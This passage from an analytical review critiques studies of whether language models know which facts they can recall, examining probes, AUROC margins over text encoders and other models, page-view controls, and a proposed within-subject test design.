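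A probe on Llama's own activations scored 0.888 on ParaRel, only 0.062 more than the text encoder. When Seo and colleagues divided the data so that no topic appeared in both training and testing, the probe's score fell to 0.703 and the encoder's fell from 0.826 to 0.576, which widened the margin to 0.128. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, the margin grew from 0.029 to 0.154. The researchers conclude that earlier studies greatly overstated models' self-awareness, and that probes use more information about the model itself when shortcuts are unavailable.

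The first conclusion is well supported, but the second depends on how they measure self-awareness. They assume that the score A of a probe is roughly the sum of two parts:

A(question and model) ≈ A(question) + A(model)

The model's part is then calculated by subtracting the encoder's score from the total. But AUROC scores don't literally add up this way, because a useless predictor scores 0.5, so two useless sources would add up to a perfect 1.0. The difference shows how much the activations add to this particular encoder, which isn't a measure of the model's self-knowledge.

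The size of the margin also depends on how far the encoder falls short of a perfect score. On the original ParaRel questions, the encoder fell short by 0.174, and the probe closed 35 per cent of that gap. With topics separated, the encoder fell short by 0.424, and the probe closed 30 per cent. By this measure, the probe's contribution did not grow. Neither way of measuring is uniquely correct, so a conclusion that depends on which one is used is not secure.

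The probe's margin over the encoder also did not grow on every set. On Explain, which asks for longer answers, it shrank from 0.153 to 0.067 when the researchers separated the topics. On Mintaka, a set of trivia questions, it seems to have risen only from 0.104 to 0.112 after they separated topics and removed questions with only two possible answers. They report the original margin as 0.085, but this is apparently an arithmetic error, since the original scores they give are 0.771 for the probe and 0.667 for the encoder.

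Subtraction can make the margin too small or too large. If the encoder and Llama both represent how well known a name is, the method attributes all of that information to the question. But Llama probably extracts more information from questions than a small encoder does, so some of the margin may reflect features of the question that the encoder didn't capture. Even a large margin would not be evidence against the familiarity explanation, because Llama's familiarity with a name is itself information about Llama.

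Another of their results comes closer to measuring retrieval. They told Llama to answer in one word and measured its confidence by the probabilities at the answer's first token. On ParaRel, this measure scored 0.692 with the original topics and 0.731 with topics separated. The probe's score fell sharply on the new topics, to below that of this measure. Confidence in an attempted answer can still reflect association rather than knowledge, since Ni and colleagues' partial correlations linked such confidence to co-occurrence even for wrong answers.

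### Using another model as the predictor

A large model is a stricter comparison than a small encoder because it can understand the question as well as the tested model does. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B to predict their own success and each other's on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects. The table gives the AUROC for predictors given only the question.

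| Predictor | Predicting Qwen's success | Predicting Llama's success |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.753 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.747 |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little special knowledge of their own correctness. They emphasise that the two predictors were almost equally accurate, at 83.1 and 82.8 per cent for Qwen's success and 78.2 and 77.6 per cent for Llama's. But this comparison could hardly have revealed any self-knowledge, because always predicting success would have been about as accurate. Qwen answered 83.5 per cent of MMLU questions correctly, and Llama 78.3 per cent.

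The AUROCs are more informative. Qwen predicted its own success better than Llama did, by 0.031, and also predicted Llama's success slightly better than Llama did, by 0.006. Qwen may simply be the better predictor. Averaging the advantage each model has on its own answers removes that effect, because any general superiority of Qwen's counts for it in one comparison and against it in the other:

(0.031 − 0.006) / 2 ≈ 0.013

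The same calculation for two pairs of smaller models gives 0.005 and 0.009. Self-prediction is ahead in all three averages, but by so little that chance could explain it. Each test had only about 3,500 questions, and Xiao and colleagues give no margins of error for these scores.

The Anthropic team that introduced P(IK) had already run a similar test. They took two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with the same design but different training text, and trained each to predict both its own and the other's success on TriviaQA. In predicting A's success, A scored 0.8633 and B scored 0.8631. In predicting B's success, B scored 0.8717 and A scored 0.8460. On average, the model predicting its own success again scored about 0.013 higher than the other model. The Anthropic team called these results "mixed but encouraging", whereas Xiao and colleagues took an effect of about the same size as evidence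 against self-knowledge.

The Anthropic team also compared the two models on questions that only one of them answered correctly. On the 650 that only A got right, A's average P(IK) was 0.463 and B's was 0.409. On the 826 that only B got right, B's average was 0.477 and A's was 0.408. Each model was more confident on the questions it could answer. Familiarity can explain this pattern, but the general difficulty of the questions can't.

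When Xiao and colleagues showed the predictor the answer as well as the question, knowledge of the subject mattered more than which model had produced the answer. Qwen predicted whether Llama's answers were right with an AUROC of 0.875, while Llama scored only 0.788 on its own answers. A predictor that sees an answer can check it against what it knows, and Qwen knew more of the correct answers than Llama did.

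Records of other models' successes also helped with prediction. The researchers trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on the questions and answers of eight models, and another only on its own. The copy trained on eight models predicted Qwen3-8B's success better, with an AUROC of 0.867 against 0.835. These predictors also saw the answers, so part of the gain comes from marking answers better. But even without seeing the answers, the version trained on eight models was about two percentage points more accurate than versions trained on one, presumably because different models tend to find the same questions hard.

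If models differ very little, even perfect self-knowledge would give them only a small advantage. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, estimated how much of a model's behaviour is specific to it:

model-specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

Here r is the correlation between a model's success rates on various topics and the average rates of other models, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. On the capability test, the model-specific share of the variation was about 0.04. Models that saw the exact questions predicted their own success rates with a correlation of 0.43. Their predictions for capable AI agents in general matched their own success rates about as well (0.40), and the average of other models' predictions about themselves matched them better (0.62). Because so little of the variation was model-specific, this result is weak evidence against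 self-knowledge. It also concerns success rates on whole topics, which a model could predict without knowing which facts it lacks.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) studied a different task and found that a model's explanation of its own answer helped to predict its later behaviour more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer. This is evidence that models have some knowledge of how they will behave, but it doesn't show that they know which facts they can recall.

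### Questions on which models disagree

Agreement between models can also hide self-knowledge. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) found that three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters succeeded or failed together on about 80 per cent of factual questions. If Llama can answer a question, Qwen probably can too, so a probe that detects whether Qwen can answer it will also predict Llama's success.

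Researchers trained probes to predict each model's success, either from its own activations or from those of another model. On full sets of factual questions, a model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. When the researchers kept only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, the probe on a model's own activations did better in all nine combinations of three models and three factual datasets. They found no such advantage in mathematics.

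The advantage was small. Ashuach and colleagues put it at about 5 per cent, but this is a share of the distance between the other model's probe and a perfect score:

share closed = (own − other) / (1 − other)

In an extended version of the test that added a fourth, larger model, the gain for the original three was only 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC, averaged over layers. The formula also gives the scores themselves. For Gemma 2 9B on TriviaQA, a gain of 0.034 closed 6.8 per cent of the distance to a perfect score, so on disagreements the other model's probe must have scored about 0.50 and Gemma's own about 0.53. On all TriviaQA questions, Gemma's own probe scored about 0.75. Across the nine combinations, the models' own probes scored roughly 0.50 to 0.57 on disagreements, and 0.53 to 0.59 at the best layers.

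Most of what these probes learned was therefore useful only on questions where models agree. The questions where they disagree are probably near the limit of each model's knowledge, and success on them may be hard to predict by any method. Still, these low scores are some evidence against the claim that such probes mainly detect access to particular answers.

The other model's probe was also at a disadvantage. The researchers trained it on all the questions, where the two models usually succeed together, so it could learn to treat signs that the other model knows an answer as signs that the tested model does. On questions where the models disagree, those signs lead to the wrong prediction. This disadvantage can arise only if activations carry information specific to each model, so the result is still evidence that such information exists, but it is a less reliable measure of how much there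 is.

The advantage first appeared about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the network and then grew. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that it reflects each model's retrieval from memory. But recognition could produce a similar pattern, since Ferrando and colleagues found that features for known and unknown names work best in the middle layers. Another test by Ashuach and colleagues also suggests a role for familiarity, because much of the ability to predict success on factual questions remained when they reduced the questions to names and other nouns. Those nouns can include words such as "capital" that reveal the relation, so this result fits both the association version and the subject version.

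### Controlling for page views

In the graded study of Polish names, Brzezinka tested whether the familiarity score predicts errors beyond what page views predict. The method was a likelihood-ratio test. It compares a statistical model that predicts errors from page views and the kind of subject with one that also uses the familiarity score:

LR = 2 × (ln L₂ − ln L₁)

L₁ and L₂ are the probabilities that the first and second models assign to the observed errors. A large LR means the familiarity score adds information. The improvement was statistically significant in Bielik-11B (p = 0.013) and Qwen3-14B (p < 0.001).

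The smaller p-value is less trustworthy because the usual way of calculating these p-values needs many cases of both success and failure, and Qwen3-14B had very few successes. Neither p-value measures how much the familiarity score improves the predictions. The preprint describes the same question as still open shortly before it reports the test, so this analysis was probably added late.

Brzezinka also claims a practical advantage for Bielik-11B. One system answers the questions with the highest familiarity scores first, and the other starts with the subjects that have the most page views. The measure, *AURC* (the area under the risk–coverage curve), averages the error rate over every possible stopping point:

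AURC = (1/n) × Σ (errors among the first k questions / k)

Lower values are better, because a good system puts the questions it will get wrong at the end. Brzezinka reports 0.662 for the familiarity score and 0.606 for page views. As printed, these numbers contradict the claim, because they would mean that page views did better. The main table gives 0.701 for the familiarity score instead. The first two numbers may be swapped, or they may come from a different set of questions.

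If familiarity drives a model's judgments, measuring it directly from the model's activations should predict errors better than page views do. So even if activations clearly predict errors better than page views, that would not count against the familiarity explanation. The same applies to the refusal comparisons between famous and obscure subjects, since two equally popular subjects can differ in how familiar they are to a model.

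*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) applies a similar control to stated confidence. The study put misleading text in the prompt and recorded whether models followed it. Among items classed as low-certainty, the subject's popularity did not significantly predict whether a model followed the text (p = 0.27), but the model's stated confidence did (p < 0.001). The researchers suggest that knowing the fact makes a model both more confident and harder to mislead. They also report that models were more confident about popular subjects even where popularity did not help predict their decisions.

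A subject's popularity therefore seems to inflate the model's confidence without accounting for all of it. The study controlled only for popularity, so the rest could come from access to the fact, but also from the model's own familiarity with the subject or a strong association with a particular answer.

### Believing an answer and being right

All the comparisons so far concern whether a model has information about the correctness of its own answers. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) separates whether an answer is correct from whether the model accepts it as correct. The two usually go together, so a probe trained on right and wrong answers could learn to detect either.

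Lu tested four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics problems and questions about film actors. Each model answered every question eight times, and Lu kept one right and one wrong answer where both existed. The model then judged each answer when asked "Do you believe the answer above is correct?" Lu used only pairs in which the probability of "yes" was at least 0.7 or at most 0.3 for both answers. This gives four groups:

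| | Model accepts the answer | Model rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | A | B |
| **Wrong answer** | C | D |

A direction that represents correctness should give higher scores to group B than to group C. One that represents acceptance should do the opposite. Lu first took the average activations at the end of the answer for group A and subtracted those for group D. This direction is the sum of an acceptance part and a correctness part:

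A − D = ½[(A − B) + (C − D)] + ½[(A − C) + (B − D)]

Beyond the early layers, the combined direction usually ranked wrong answers that the model accepted above right answers that it rejected. The acceptance part carried over from mathematics to films and from films to mathematics in all four models, but the correctness part did not, and on average it ranked wrong answers above right ones. Even a direction computed only from whether answers were right or wrong followed acceptance in all eight comparisons between the two subjects.

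These results suggest that probes for correctness may partly measure the model's belief in its answer. If a model wrongly names Joachim Sauer as Merkel's supervisor and accepts that answer, such a probe could give the answer a high score. The model's belief might come from a strong association between the two names, as Koriat's account of people's feeling of knowing would suggest. The pattern persisted after Lu controlled for the probability and length of the answers, so it doesn't simply reflect how likely the model was to produce each answer.

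Lu kept one right and one wrong answer to every question, so the subject's fame was the same for both. Fame therefore can't explain the overall difference between right and wrong answers, though it could still affect which answers a model accepts. But Lu selected unusual cases in which a model was confident and misjudged its own answer, and warns that this selection doesn't show how common they are. Lu also took the activations from after the answer, so the results may not apply to judgments made from the question alone.

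### Comparing facts about the same subject

Researchers need to compare different facts about the same subject to find out whether a judgment made before answering depends on more than the subject. The other controls don't account for the model's own familiarity with the subject.

| Comparison | What it helps to rule out | What could still explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| With a text encoder | Topic and question form | The model's familiarity with the subject |
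| With another model | Difficulty common to both models | Familiarity specific to one model |
| At equal page views | Public popularity | Familiarity that page views don't measure |
| Between facts about one subject | Popularity and familiarity of the subject | Easier relations, or stronger associations |

Brzezinka's studies use the reverse design, keeping the question fixed and changing the name. That is a good way to find a familiarity signal, but it can't show whether a model distinguishes between facts about one person.

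A within-subject test would take a person about whom the model knows some facts and lacks others, and pair each known fact with each unknown one:

within-subject AUROC = share of pairs in which the known fact gets the higher score

Any score that depends only on the person is the same for both facts, and ties count as half, so it gets exactly 0.5, however accurately it measures familiarity.

The data for such a test already exist. Tamoyan and colleagues found 1,865 subjects for which Gemma 2 2B had at least one known and one unknown fact. Using one such pair per subject, the 95 per cent margin of error would be about 0.023, small enough to detect even a weak effect. But they report their probe's performance over all subjects together, and no published study appears to have compared known and unknown facts about the same subject while also controlling for the relation.

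Without that control, a probe could do well just by learning which relations are easier to recall. Researchers can remove this shortcut by pairing people with opposite gaps. Suppose a model knows the birthplace of one footballer but not her first club, and knows the first club of another but not her birthplace. It might give these values of J, the yes-or-no score:

| | Birthplace | First club |
|---|---|---|
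| First footballer | 0.8 (known) | 0.5 (not known) |
| Second footballer | 0.6 (not known) | 0.7 (known) |

The test compares the differences:

D = (0.8 − 0.5) − (0.6 − 0.7) = 0.4

If J were the sum of a value for the person and a value for the relation, D would be zero. Familiarity with either footballer and any general tendency to say yes to questions about birthplaces both cancel out. A positive average D over many such pairs would show that the judgment depends on the combination of person and relation, and would refute the subject version of the familiarity explanation.

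The association version could still be true, because the model may have read a lot about the first footballer's childhood and the second one's early career. To test it, researchers would need pairs in which the person and the relation appear together equally often in documents that don't give the answer. For example, many articles might mention a footballer's birth without naming the town. If J were still higher for the facts the model could recall, the difference would be hard to explain by subject familiarity, the difficulty of the relation or this kind of association.
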